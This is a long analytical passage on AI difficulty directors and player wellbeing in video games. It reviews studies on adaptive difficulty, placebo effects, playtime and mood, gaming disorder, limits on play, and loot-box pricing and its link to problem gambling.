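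The literature review *Game Difficulty Balancing* (2025) reports that no approach consistently does best, whether difficulty is fixed, chosen by the player, or adjusted to the player's performance or emotion. This fits the null result from Cutting and colleagues' experiment on balancing difficulty and skill. Adaptive difficulty probably helps people who would otherwise find the game far too easy or too hard, but there is little evidence that fine-tuning the odds makes other players happier.

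Adaptation can also make people feel more competent than they are. The review cites research by Constant and Levieux (2019), in which players of adaptive games overestimated their chances when betting on their own success. A director could therefore raise a player's competence score by secretly weakening the enemies. This may not matter to someone unwinding after work, but it matters more to a player who wants to improve or is about to enter a tournament.

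### Enjoying an adaptation that isn't there

Even a well-run comparison can mislead if players know which version adapts. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, told people that a game contained adaptive AI when it didn't. According to Inverse, 21 people who had never played the survival game *Don't Starve* tried it twice. They felt more immersed when they believed an AI was adjusting the game for them. Playing twice could have affected their answers, but the description of Denisova's (2018) dataset shows that the researchers also ran a version that compared separate groups.

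Immersion isn't the same as enjoyment, since a player can be thoroughly absorbed in a game that is making her miserable. But in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (2019), Denisova and Cairns write that merely expecting adaptation can increase enjoyment too. They also report that real adaptation improves the experience, so the placebo effect doesn't show that difficulty adjustment is useless. It does mean that a studio can't credit its algorithm with every improvement that follows an announcement about clever new AI. To separate the two effects, researchers could use four groups:

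| | Told that the game adapts | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Game adapts** | Adaptation and expectation | Adaptation alone |
| **Game doesn't adapt** | Expectation alone | Neither |

Suppose that average enjoyment, on a ten-point scale, is 6.0 with neither, 6.3 with adaptation alone, 6.5 with expectation alone and 6.8 with both. A study that compared only the first and last of these would credit the software with a gain of 0.8, when its own contribution was 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

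The placebo results also suggest that directors may not always need to be secret. EA hid its adjustments to protect players' sense of accomplishment, but Denisova and Cairns concluded that, at least in some circumstances, developers needn't worry about telling players that a game adapts. *Adaptive Technologies in Digital Games* (Denisova, 2016) found that detailed information about the adaptation increased immersion and led players to change their tactics.

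Those changes in tactics could be a problem for a director, because some players will fail on purpose if they know that the game gets easier afterward. *Call of Duty* players call this "reverse boosting," and Activision warns that it is easy to do when a skill rating counts self-inflicted deaths. In a competitive game, it also ruins matches for other people. A studio could reduce the risk by telling players that skill affects matchmaking, and roughly how much, without publishing the exact formula. A single-player game has much less reason for secrecy, because a player who loses on purpose to get an easier level is only choosing a lower difficulty in an awkward way.

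Learning about an adjustment before playing is also very different from discovering it later. A player who finds out after six months that the game arranged her proudest victory may feel cheated and doubt her other victories. The placebo experiments didn't test the effects of such a late discovery. *Game Difficulty Balancing* says that hidden adjustments can reduce trust, that players more readily accept help after an obvious failure than changes that seem arbitrary, and that experienced players may feel hidden help diminishes their achievements. These claims are plausible, but the review contains no new experiment. Good evidence would have to follow players after they discovered an adjustment.

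If people enjoy a game more because they think it is adapting to help them, they may also enjoy it less because they think it is rigging their matches, even when it isn't. Suspicion alone could have made *Marvel Rivals* less enjoyable for players who thought it used engagement-optimized matchmaking. Such suspicions are hard to dispel when a studio keeps its matchmaking secret, because players can't check whether its denials are true.

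### The experiment that would settle it

The experiments with the best data on retention have the worst data on enjoyment, and the reverse is also true.

| Study | Time covered | What players did | What players felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activision | One month | Returns, quitting, match results | Inferred from earlier surveys |
| Ascarza and colleagues | 30 days after the change | Returns, rounds, spending | Not measured |
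| *Match experiences affect interest* | 42 days | Churn | Not measured |
| Xue and colleagues | About four months | Rounds, playtime, revenue | Not measured |
| Colwell and Glavin | Test sessions | Levels reached, length of games | Enjoyment |

Cutting and colleagues measured enjoyment and engagement together, but they didn't test a director that learns over months what keeps each person playing. The two objectives seem most likely to diverge with that kind of director.

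To find out, a studio could randomly assign players to three groups for six months. One group would get fixed difficulty, another a director that maximizes return visits, and the third a director that maximizes players' next-day ratings of how glad they are that they played. The two directors should otherwise be the same, including in the changes they can make.

González-Duque, Palm and Risi (2021), in *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling*, show how to keep a director's predictions separate from its goal. Their software predicts the time t(x) that a player will need for a puzzle x, then looks for the puzzle that maximizes

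−(t(x) − g)²

where g is the time the designer wants the puzzle to take. The expression is highest when the predicted time equals g. For Sudoku, they set g to three minutes and let the software choose how many digits to fill in at the start. A designer who wanted a harder puzzle could raise g without changing how the software learns about the player. In the proposed experiment, the directors would likewise share the same data and the same menu of changes, but one would choose for predicted return visits and the other for predicted gladness.

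The studio would need to survey random samples from every group, including people who had stopped playing. If it surveyed only current players, a director that drove unhappy people away would appear to have made players happier. The studio should also tell half of each group how their director works, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of players' expectations about it.

Assigning individual players to test groups won't work well for matchmaking, because giving one player easier matches gives their opponents harder ones. Activision noted that in some designs, friends can mix the groups by playing together. The studio could assign whole regions instead, but it would need many of them because players in different regions also differ in other ways.

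Adding the surveys needn't make such a test much bigger. By the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people, where δ is the size of the difference and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the studio measures. To detect a change in next-day returns from 30% to 31%, σ² is about 0.21 and δ is 0.01, so each group needs about 33,000 players. To detect a difference in enjoyment of a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs only about 1,600 answers. Even if one player in twenty replied, a test large enough for retention would be large enough for enjoyment. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, so the studio should also press a smaller random sample harder for answers, perhaps by paying them.

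If the return-visit director produced more play and equal or greater enjoyment after six months, its defenders would have much better evidence than they have now. If people in that group came back more often but were less glad they had, that would seriously weaken the argument from choice, at least for that game. If the groups hardly differed, that would suggest studios could choose the director players prefer with little loss.

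As a cheaper first step, a studio could run both directors on the same recorded games before giving either to players, and note where their choices differ. The directors might agree nearly all the time, for example on helping a player who has failed the same level thirty times. Designers could then look closely at the cases where they disagree, such as a player on her fifth straight win who seems about to log off happy.

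## Whether more play leaves people better or worse off

Until a studio runs an experiment like that, the best evidence about wellbeing comes from studies of how long people play and how they feel. These studies don't show that an extra hour of play usually leaves the average adult player better or worse off. They therefore don't support designing a director to maximize playtime or to end sessions early for that player.

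### Logged hours and how players feel

Most older studies asked people how long they played, which people remember badly. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) instead used company logs for 471 players of EA's *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and 2,756 players of Nintendo's *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, matched with a survey about the players' feelings over the previous two weeks. Logged time explained only about 15% of the variation in players' own estimates of how long they had played.

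People who played more felt slightly better. Playing ten extra hours over the two weeks was associated with a mood 0.10 standard deviations better in the first game and 0.06 better in the second, *Animal Crossing*. At that second rate, a difference of half a standard deviation would correspond to about 80 extra hours, or nearly six a day. The survey couldn't show whether playing improved people's mood, whether cheerful people played more, or whether free time led to both. Fewer than 2% of the people invited took part, and the survey ran during a pandemic that had closed off many other hobbies.

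Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, followed 38,935 adults who played one of seven games, including the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport* and the space game *Eve Online*. Players answered up to three surveys about two weeks apart, and the publishers supplied six weeks of logs. The analysis compared each player with her own usual level. In simplified form, it estimated

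W(t) = a·W(t−1) + b·H(t−1) + error

where W is how far her wellbeing is above its usual level, H is how far her daily hours are above theirs, and t counts fortnights. The number b is the effect of an extra daily hour on wellbeing in the next fortnight.

The estimated effect of play on mood (b) was about 0.03 on a 13-point scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16). The effect on life satisfaction was −0.04 on an 11-point scale (−0.15 to 0.09). Vuorre and colleagues calculated that a typical player would need to play about ten more hours *per day* to notice a change in mood. They also tested the reverse and found that a player's mood barely predicted how much she would play next.

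This method removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as personality, but a week off work could still raise both hours and mood. Only 0.1% to 3% of the players invited to the study responded, depending on the game, and many dropped out. Whether the estimates showed play improving or worsening mood depended on what the researchers assumed about the dropouts' feelings. Most players' hours also changed little during the study, by about half an hour a day on average. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a director that persuades someone to play for three more hours every night.

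Other studies of logged play had similar results. PsyPost reports that Ballou, Sewall and colleagues (2023) surveyed 414 adults six times over 12 weeks and found no practically significant link between playtime and wellbeing. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* found no evidence of a link over periods from one hour to one year, among 703 adults who together played 150 Nintendo Switch games for more than 140,000 hours. The researchers couldn't rule out a small effect, but they thought a meaningful one lasting more than two hours after play was unlikely.

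The reasons people play seem to matter more than how long they play. In the seven-game study, players who enjoyed a game more than usual later reported somewhat better mood and life satisfaction, while those who felt more pressure to play tended to report worse, though these effects were also small.

### Mood during a single session

Play can improve someone's evening without having a lasting effect on her life. *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play* (Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues, 2024) measured players' mood during a special edition of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning dirty objects with a pressure washer. A character in the game occasionally asked, "How are you feeling right now?" and players answered on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. They analyzed about 162,000 answers from 8,695 adults.

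Average mood rose from 0.749 at the start of a session to 0.783 during play. In a more detailed analysis, mood rose by 0.068 in the first 15 minutes, then stayed fairly level for the next few hours. People who started in a low mood improved most. For comparison, earlier studies linked reading and watching television with a mood boost of about 2%, a walk with 9% and exercise with 11%. Those studies measured each boost against the person's average mood across all activities, so the comparison is rough.

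The study had no control group, so we don't know how much players would have cheered up just by sitting down after work. The players had also chosen to download the research edition, which suggests they liked the game.

Even if the game caused the whole improvement, that wouldn't justify longer sessions. Suppose a director keeps a player for three hours instead of one. Her mood probably stays about as good as it was after the first 15 minutes, so the extra time prolongs her good mood without improving it. Whether she is better off depends on what she would have done instead. She may have lost nothing if she would have watched television, but she may be worse off if she missed sleep or a walk with a friend.

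### The console lotteries

During the pandemic, Japanese shops couldn't get enough Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 consoles, so they held lotteries for the right to buy one. This created something close to a randomized experiment. The winners and losers had all wanted a console, which makes them much easier to compare than players and non-players.

In *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 8,192 survey responses from people aged 10 to 69 who had entered lotteries for the chance to buy a Switch or PlayStation 5. Winning a Switch lottery reduced psychological distress by 0.18 standard deviations. Winning a PlayStation 5 lottery reduced it by 0.08 and raised life satisfaction by 0.15. Winners also reported playing about half an hour more per day.

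To estimate the effect of an extra hour, Egami and colleagues used the lottery result as an instrumental variable, meaning something random that changes how much people play. In its simplest form, the method divides the effect of winning on wellbeing by the effect of winning on playtime. For life satisfaction, this gives

0.15 / 0.53 ≈ 0.28

standard deviations per extra daily hour, close to their full estimate of 0.27.

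This calculation works only if winning affects wellbeing solely through hours played. But a winner may also be pleased to own something scarce, or may spend the same hours on better games. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for hours are more open to this problem than their estimates for owning a console, which they prefer. They also found smaller benefits from playing more than three hours a day. The pandemic may have enlarged the effects, since people were more distressed than usual and had fewer alternatives to gaming.

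The lotteries are better causal evidence than the seven-game study. But they tested the effect of giving people a console they had been trying to buy, while Vuorre and colleagues measured ordinary changes in play among people who already had the game. A director changes the game itself to keep the player longer than she would otherwise stay. She may benefit as the lottery winners did if she stays because the maps are better, but the lottery results are weak evidence about a player who stays because the next match starts before she can put down the controller.

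### What an average near zero can hide

In the *PowerWash Simulator* study, the average change in mood was 0.034, but the change varied between players with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the share of players whose mood improves is

Φ(0.034 / 0.058) = Φ(0.59) ≈ 72%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The model therefore predicts that about 28% of similar players feel no better or feel worse, even though the average is positive.

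An average effect of zero can hide much larger effects on some players. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra play makes 5% of players worse off by half a standard deviation and everyone else better off by 0.026 standard deviations. The average effect is almost exactly zero, but in a game with 100,000 players, 5,000 would be noticeably worse off and the other 95,000 would have gained too little to notice. With a larger survey, researchers could measure the average more precisely, but they would not find the 5,000 unless they looked for people who responded differently.

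This doesn't show that such a group exists, because the same average would appear if play affected nobody, or if it greatly helped a few people and slightly harmed the rest. But some evidence suggests that the effects differ. In the lottery study, the PlayStation 5 seemed to help adolescents and women less than other people, while the Switch seemed to help younger people more. Vuorre and colleagues also estimated that effects probably vary between games.

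An overall correlation between playtime and wellbeing can mislead. *Time Spent Gaming, Device Type, Addiction Scores, and Well-being* reports a survey of English adolescents in which the correlation between total playtime and wellbeing was almost exactly zero in the full sample. But among the 3,970 who said they played for at least three and a half hours a day, those who spent more time on a computer or console had slightly higher wellbeing (a correlation of 0.12), while those who spent more time on phone games had lower wellbeing. Heavy players with higher scores on a gaming addiction questionnaire also had lower wellbeing.

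Computer and console time was also associated with higher addiction scores (0.37). Long hours were thus weak evidence that a player was doing well and somewhat stronger evidence that she had symptoms associated with doing badly. The adolescents estimated their own hours, and the survey can't establish causation. Still, a director that had only each player's total hours would miss both patterns.

### Whether a good session leads to more play

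In the survey by Ryan and colleagues, players whose needs were better satisfied planned to keep playing for longer, but people don't always do what they plan. In *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) tested whether people played more after satisfying sessions.

Part of their data came from *Open Play*, a public dataset by the same group that combines surveys with logs from Nintendo, Xbox, Steam and phones. It covers about 2,000 adults in the United States and Britain, surveyed over 12 weeks. For the new analysis, the researchers used about 11,000 daily observations of 555 American players from this dataset, along with about 102,000 sessions from 9,000 players of *PowerWash Simulator*.

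In both groups, need satisfaction was closely related to how people said they felt, but had little or no relationship with whether they played again soon, how long their sessions lasted or how quickly they returned. This makes some sense, since someone who loved last night's game may still have to work tonight.

The result suggests that short-term engagement does little to reward a director for treating players well. Whether a director makes an evening more or less satisfying, next-day play may hardly change, so the director may not learn from its successes or failures. The study doesn't rule out a stronger effect over months, as players gradually abandon games that frustrate them, and it didn't test deliberate attempts to improve need satisfaction. Still, a director trained on next-day returns would be relying on a link that Ballou and colleagues could barely find.

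### When play becomes compulsive

Some people lose control over their play. ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's manual of diseases, defines gaming disorder by three features:

- **Impaired control**, for example over when to start, how long to play or when to stop.
- **Increasing priority** for gaming, until it displaces other interests and daily activities.
- **Continuation or escalation** despite negative consequences.

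The pattern must also cause significant distress or seriously impair the person's family life, education, work or another important area. It must normally last at least 12 months, though a clinician can diagnose severe cases sooner.

The definition sets no number of hours. Someone who practices for a tournament for 35 hours a week may not meet it, while someone who plays for 15 and keeps missing work because of it might. In an interview study by Karhulahti and colleagues, described in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), people with disordered play said that gaming got in the way of the life they wanted, whereas intensive esports players had made it part of that life.

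Estimates of how common gaming disorder is vary widely. Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people worldwide have it, or about 2% when they kept only studies with stricter sampling. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017), using the American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria, estimated that 0.3% to 1% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis. The studies use different questionnaires and cutoffs. Some sample only players, who have higher rates than the general population, and some recruit volunteers from gaming forums.

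Questionnaires also produce false alarms, which matter a lot when a condition is rare. If 1% of people have the disorder, and a questionnaire catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, the measured rate would be about 3%. About two-thirds of the people flagged would not have the disorder. A clinical interview can correct such errors, but interviewing thousands of people is expensive.

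Researchers also dispute the diagnosis. Supporters see a behavioral addiction that resembles substance use disorders and occurs alongside isolation, other mental illness and low life satisfaction. A recognized diagnosis can help people get treatment and gives researchers a common definition. Critics say that much of the evidence is poor and that the questionnaires overestimate how common serious problems are. Some think compulsive play is usually a way of coping with another problem, such as depression. Egami and colleagues add that the diagnosis has stigmatized young people who play normally.

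The critics are probably right that many surveys overstate the problem. The argument about coping is a weaker objection to the diagnosis, because a habit that began as a response to depression can become a problem of its own, as drinking often does. A studio doesn't need to settle the dispute over the diagnosis before it acts. If a player says she keeps trying to stop and can't, the AI director shouldn't try to keep her playing.

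### Which comes first

Studies that follow young people over time suggest that distress can be both a cause and a result of heavy play. Cutting someone's hours might help a great deal if the play is causing the distress, but it may remove a comfort without helping with the distress if the distress is causing the play.

Gentile and colleagues (2011) followed about 3,000 schoolchildren in Singapore for two years. Children who were more impulsive, less socially skilled or already played more were more likely to become what the researchers called pathological gamers. Those who did tended to become more depressed and anxious afterward and do worse at school, while those who stopped tended to improve. Lemmens, Valkenburg and Peter (2011) surveyed 543 Dutch adolescent gamers twice, six months apart. Loneliness, low self-esteem and poor social skills preceded pathological gaming, which preceded more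 loneliness.

These studies measured problem play rather than hours, which may explain why they found effects on wellbeing when the studies of logged playtime mostly didn't. Both relied on questionnaires, and a divorce in the family could have worsened a child's mood and gaming at the same time. But it is plausible that problem play and low wellbeing make each other worse. A lonely teenager who plays to escape may see her friends less and become lonelier. A director that optimizes for engagement could add to this while detecting only that she keeps playing.

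### What happened when governments and companies limited play

In November 2019, China limited people under 18 to an hour and a half of online games per day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, it cut the limit to one hour in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues studied the first rule with seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts, recorded by the makers of the Unity game engine. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. An average of 0.77% of accounts played heavily each week in the 11 weeks before the rule, and 0.88% in the 11 weeks after. The increase was below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful effect, and several other countries had larger increases, so they didn't interpret it as a backlash. Play didn't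 fall after the 2021 rule either.

Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible interpretation is that the rule failed. Children could borrow an adult's account, and thousands of small studios may not have checked ages. But the data can't show that the rule failed for children specifically, because the researchers didn't know anyone's age. The publisher Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime in its Chinese games in September 2020, though their share may have been larger before the rule took effect. If minors also made up 6.4% of heavy players in the Unity data, and all of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall figure would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, a smaller change than many ordinary week-to-week differences. The study is therefore good evidence that the rule didn't reduce heavy play overall, but weak evidence about its effect on children.

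Companies can also discourage heavy play through design. Albuquerque and Nevskaya tested this for *World of Warcraft*, a subscription game in which players earn better equipment and privileges as they advance. In a 2019 paper, they built a model of how players decide to start and stop, then used it to simulate three changes:

| Simulated change | Time in intensive, habitual play | Length of subscription |
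|---|---|---|
| Slower rewards | Fell | Rose |
| Two-hour daily limit | Fell | Rose |
| Notices of time played, with the option of a break | Rose | Rose |

European Business Review explains that slower rewards worked because players took longer to earn prizes and spent less time in a "habituated state" of heavy play. Players therefore subscribed for longer while playing more moderately. WashU Olin Business School's *Olin researcher uses World of Warcraft to explore screen addiction, solutions* (2019) reports that revenue rose as people spent a smaller share of their time gaming.

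Limiting play can be profitable here because players pay by subscription. At the time, the subscription cost about 50 cents a day, so a player who stays for 300 days pays $150 whether she plays for one hour a day or six. If moderation keeps her from burning out after 200 days, the company earns an extra $50. A company that runs a free game with an advertisement every ten minutes has much less reason to limit her hours. The simulation also assumed that real players would respond as the model predicted, and slower rewards could amount to padding even if each session is shorter.

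The result for notices suggests that the breaks Kleinberg and colleagues proposed could backfire. Albuquerque and Nevskaya think abrupt interruptions left players unsatisfied, which led them to play longer intensive sessions afterward. A pause after a match might work better than a message in the middle of a fight, though the simulation didn't compare the two.

Live tests of gentler measures are less common. *The Impact of “Use in Moderation” Corporate Social Marketing (CSM) Campaigns* (Bashirzadeh, Malek and colleagues, 2024) reports two large field experiments in a free mobile game. One was a yearlong campaign that showed people messages while they were playing excessively, and it had mixed effects on excessive play.

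Even limits that people choose for themselves can backfire. The researcher Jordan Etkin says a limit implies that any time below it is acceptable (Medical Xpress, 2021). Someone who sets a 60-minute limit may see 45 minutes as a success, even if she would otherwise have stopped after 30. A director that counts only how often players exceed their limits would not detect this extra play. Asking players how long they want to play tonight would be better than asking for the most they would tolerate.

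### What a director can infer from hours alone

Hours can help a director decide whom to ask about their play, but they are a poor basis for a diagnosis. Suppose that 2% of a game's 10,000 players have lost control of their play, and that 30% of these players spend more than four hours a day in the game, compared with 3% of everyone else. A director that flags everyone above four hours will flag 60 people who have a problem and 294 who don't. It will also miss 140 people who need help. (These numbers are invented, but a rare problem will usually produce something similar.)

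A director also has data on only part of each person's play. More than a quarter of the qualified participants in *Open Play* linked accounts on at least two gaming platforms. If a player's hours in one game fall from four to one, she may have gone to bed earlier or spent the other three hours playing a different game.

A change from a player's routine is probably more informative than her total playing time. If a player who usually stops at ten has played until four in the morning all week, the director has a reason to stop encouraging her to play and to offer a break at the end of the next match. She might be unable to stop, or she might be on holiday and playing with an old friend who lives eight time zones away. The log would look the same in both cases, so the director would have to ask her.

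## Loot boxes and personalized selling

Someone can play for only an hour a week and still spend money she needs for rent. A director that records only her hours won't detect this, but one that also runs the game's shop has a record of every purchase. If its objective includes revenue, it can use that record to sell her more.

Researchers have studied loot boxes more closely than any other way of selling things in games. By 2020, about 60% of the top-grossing mobile games had them, according to a survey cited in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025).

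### Why people open another box

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* that loot boxes use the same schedule. Any box could be the winning one, so players have no obvious point at which to stop, and they can open the next box within seconds. Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy spenders in digital games*, cite gambling research that found the speed of repetition to be one of the strongest predictors of addictive behavior.

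Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing a particular sword. A player needs 100 boxes on average, so the sword costs $200 on average. The chance that she still doesn't have it after n boxes is 0.99^n:

| Boxes opened | Money spent | Chance of still having no sword |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | $100 | 61% |
| 69 | $138 | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 229 | $458 | 10% |
| 458 | $916 | 1% |

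Most buyers who keep going pay less than the average, but about one in ten needs more than 229 boxes. Earlier failures don't improve the odds, so a player who has opened 200 boxes without success may feel that a win is due but should still expect to pay another $200.

Some games do count failures and guarantee the prize after enough of them. If the 100th box always contains the sword, the average cost falls to about $127 and nobody pays more than $200. This protects unlucky players, but it also gives them a good reason to keep buying. After 80 failures, a player is at most $40 from the sword, and if she stops, her $160 has bought nothing she wanted. She is right to think that her past spending has brought her closer, which would be a mistake without the guarantee.

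Near misses encourage players to continue without bringing them any closer to winning. The software can decide what is in the box before it plays the opening animation. If a wheel stops one notch short of a sword that players have a 1% chance of winning, the player seems to have almost won, but the chance on the next try is still 1%. Meschik and colleagues cite evidence that near misses make gamblers more persistent and more aroused.

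Players also hear much more about wins than losses. *Raid: Shadow Legends* notifies players when another player wins a rare reward, and streamers publish highlights of their best openings. If 100,000 people open ten of the $2 boxes each, a game can announce about 10,000 swords without mentioning the 990,000 boxes without one.

### Hiding the price

If there is no guarantee, the average cost of a prize is the price of a box divided by the chance of winning. This is hard to work out when the box is priced in virtual currency or the odds are vague. *Counter-Strike*, for example, shows how rare each category of item is but not the exact probability of getting a particular item, according to *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*.

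The Norwegian Consumer Council (2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary supermarket that prices everything in "SuperPoints." Shoppers can buy 700,000 points for €20, 1.8 million for €35 or 2.5 million for €42. A piece of fish priced at 100,000 points costs €2.86, €1.94 or €1.68, depending on the bundle. If the fish were a loot box with a 1% chance of a prize, the average cost of the prize would be €286, €194 or €168.

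In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused HoYoverse of obscuring the price and odds of loot boxes in its role-playing game *Genshin Impact*. *A Kids' Privacy Adventure* (Feuer, 2025) describes the complaint in detail. The game is free, but players open loot boxes to win powerful heroes. To pay for the boxes, they exchange money for one virtual currency, then exchange that for others. Each box had a 0.3% chance of containing the featured hero, so a player who opened 50 had about a 14% chance of getting it. The FTC said the game's promotions made the odds seem much better, and that players typically needed dozens of boxes, or even a few hundred, to get the hero they wanted.

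HoYoverse settled for $20 million, and no court ruled on the allegations. The company agreed to stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent, to disclose more about the odds, and to let people buy boxes directly with dollars wherever it sells them for virtual currency. Video Games Chronicle's *Genshin Impact maker fined $20m over 'deceptive' loot boxes* quotes the company as saying many of the allegations were inaccurate.

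Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair that month, agreed that HoYoverse had misled people about the odds but disagreed that its currencies were unfairly confusing. He compared the arithmetic to working out which jar of peanut butter is cheaper. That comparison is reasonable for one exchange rate, but a *Genshin Impact* player had to combine several rates with a probability that, according to the FTC, the promotions misrepresented. Unlike someone buying peanut butter, the player also didn't know what they would get.

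### What a seller gains from randomness

Loot boxes can be profitable even when buyers calculate perfectly. *Loot Box Pricing and Design* (Chen, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) models a game with many items, where the seller doesn't know which ones each player likes. If the seller offers items separately, a player buys only those she values above the price. If it sells a random item, she will pay up to the average value of what she might get, and that average varies much less between players than the value they place on a particular item.

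Suppose a game has 100 items, worth $1 each on average to a player. If its boxes never contain duplicates, the studio can charge 99 cents. She buys all 100 and gains only $1 overall. If duplicates are possible and worthless, each box is worth less to her as her collection grows. Once she has 40 items, the next box has a 60% chance of containing a new one, so it's worth 60 cents. In general, a player who lacks a share y of the items will pay y dollars. If the studio charges y, she needs about 100 ln(1/y) boxes to reach that point, so its revenue is

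100 · y · ln(1/y)

This is highest when y = 1/e, or about 0.37. She then opens about 100 boxes at 37 cents each, pays $37 and gets items worth $63.

Chen and colleagues prove that boxes without duplicates are close to the most profitable way of selling when there are many items, while boxes with duplicates earn only about 37% as much. A seemingly generous rule against duplicates can therefore leave players with almost no net benefit once the studio adjusts its price. Letting players trade in unwanted items raises what buyers gain by at most 1.4%. Lying about the odds can raise revenue considerably, so the researchers favor strict regulation of odds.

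Real buyers also misjudge probabilities. *Gacha Game* (2022), a theory paper named after the Japanese term for these lotteries, studies buyers who give too little weight to a likely loss. If a player treats a 90% chance of paying a large sum as a 75% chance, the seller can design a lottery that collects, on average, 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 times what she expects to pay.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

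*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The severity of those problems accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other game items. In their repeat survey, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), problem gamblers had spent an average of $38 on loot boxes in the past month, compared with $11 for people without gambling problems. *Adolescents and loot boxes* reports a stronger link among older teenagers, whose loot box spending and problem gambling shared about 12% of their variation.

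In a 2021 meta-analysis, Garea and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. The link is well established, but it accounts for about 7% of the variation (0.26 squared), so loot box spending is a poor way to identify individual problem gamblers.

The samples are less reliable. In the 2019 survey, 207 of the 1,172 respondents (18%) were problem gamblers, a far larger share than in the general population. The scoping review *Loot box engagement* warns that several studies overrepresent problem gamblers. This doesn't necessarily create a false correlation, but it makes the surveys a poor guide to how many players are at risk.

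The evidence that loot boxes harm wellbeing in general is weaker still. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (Etchells et al., 2022) found almost the same average wellbeing score among players who paid for loot boxes (46.1) and those who didn't (45.8). Drummond and colleagues reanalyzed the data, dividing players' loot box spending by their disposable income. They estimated that people who spent all their disposable income on loot boxes were about twice as likely to be extremely distressed as people who spent none. Only about 0.3% of the sample spent that much, and the link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for problem gambling. They found no such link in a second dataset, from China. It makes sense to judge spending against what a player can afford, but we don't yet have good evidence that loot boxes lower most buyers'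 wellbeing.

There are at least three explanations for the link with gambling, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should expect |
|---|---|
| Loot boxes lead people to gamble | Buyers who don't gamble are more likely to start later |
| Loot boxes attract people who already gamble | Gamblers spend less if a game removes the boxes |
| Some people have trouble controlling all their spending | Gamblers overspend on fixed items too, and switch to them if the boxes disappear |

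Researchers have tested the first by following people over time. Brooks and Clark (2023) surveyed young adults twice, six months apart. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the second survey, but spending on fixed items did not predict this. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, tried to repeat this in British Columbia. After they removed bots and unreliable answers, only 54 non-gamblers remained at follow-up, seven of whom had started gambling. These numbers were too small to show a significant effect on who started, although earlier loot box spending predicted how much people later spent on gambling.

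Palmer and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with prior expectations. They found that each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 27% higher odds of starting to gamble. But they took their prior expectations from the 2023 study, so this result isn't fully independent support for the earlier finding.

Other studies of teenagers mostly found similar results. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 scoping review, found five longitudinal studies of adolescents, all of which linked things like loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling advertisements to later gambling problems. Of four studies of adults, two found such a link and two did not. Timing alone doesn't prove causation, because an impulsive teenager might try loot boxes at 15 and betting at 18 without the first leading to the second.

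The developer of *Heroes of the Storm* created something closer to an experiment when it removed loot boxes from the game. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compares 112 players' spending before and after. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterward, which is hard to explain if they overspend on whatever a game sells. But the result disappeared in some analyses under a stricter statistical test, and the study had no comparison group of players who still had loot boxes.

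Surveys that compare types of purchase also suggest that the third explanation is incomplete. *The associations between autistic characteristics and microtransaction spending* found that problem gambling correlated more strongly with loot box spending (0.34) than with spending on non-random items (0.25). Symptoms of gaming disorder correlated more strongly with spending on non-random items (0.32) than with loot box spending (0.26). So randomness seems to matter for gambling, but a game that replaced its loot boxes with expensive fixed items might still take a lot of money from people who have trouble controlling their play.

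I think the second explanation has the best support, and the first is plausible, especially for teenagers. Palmer and colleagues say that experiments are needed to establish cause. A studio has reason for concern either way. Drummond and colleagues point out that even if loot boxes merely attract people with gambling problems, the studio still earns a disproportionate share of its revenue from those people.

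### Where the money comes from

Close and colleagues (2021) pooled survey data from 7,767 people who bought loot boxes. The top 5%, who spent more than $100 a month, provided half the revenue. Spending correlated with problem gambling (0.34) but barely with earnings (0.02), so we can't assume that the big spenders are rich. *Loot box engagement* notes that people with gambling problems were overrepresented in these data too, which probably inflates their share of the revenue.

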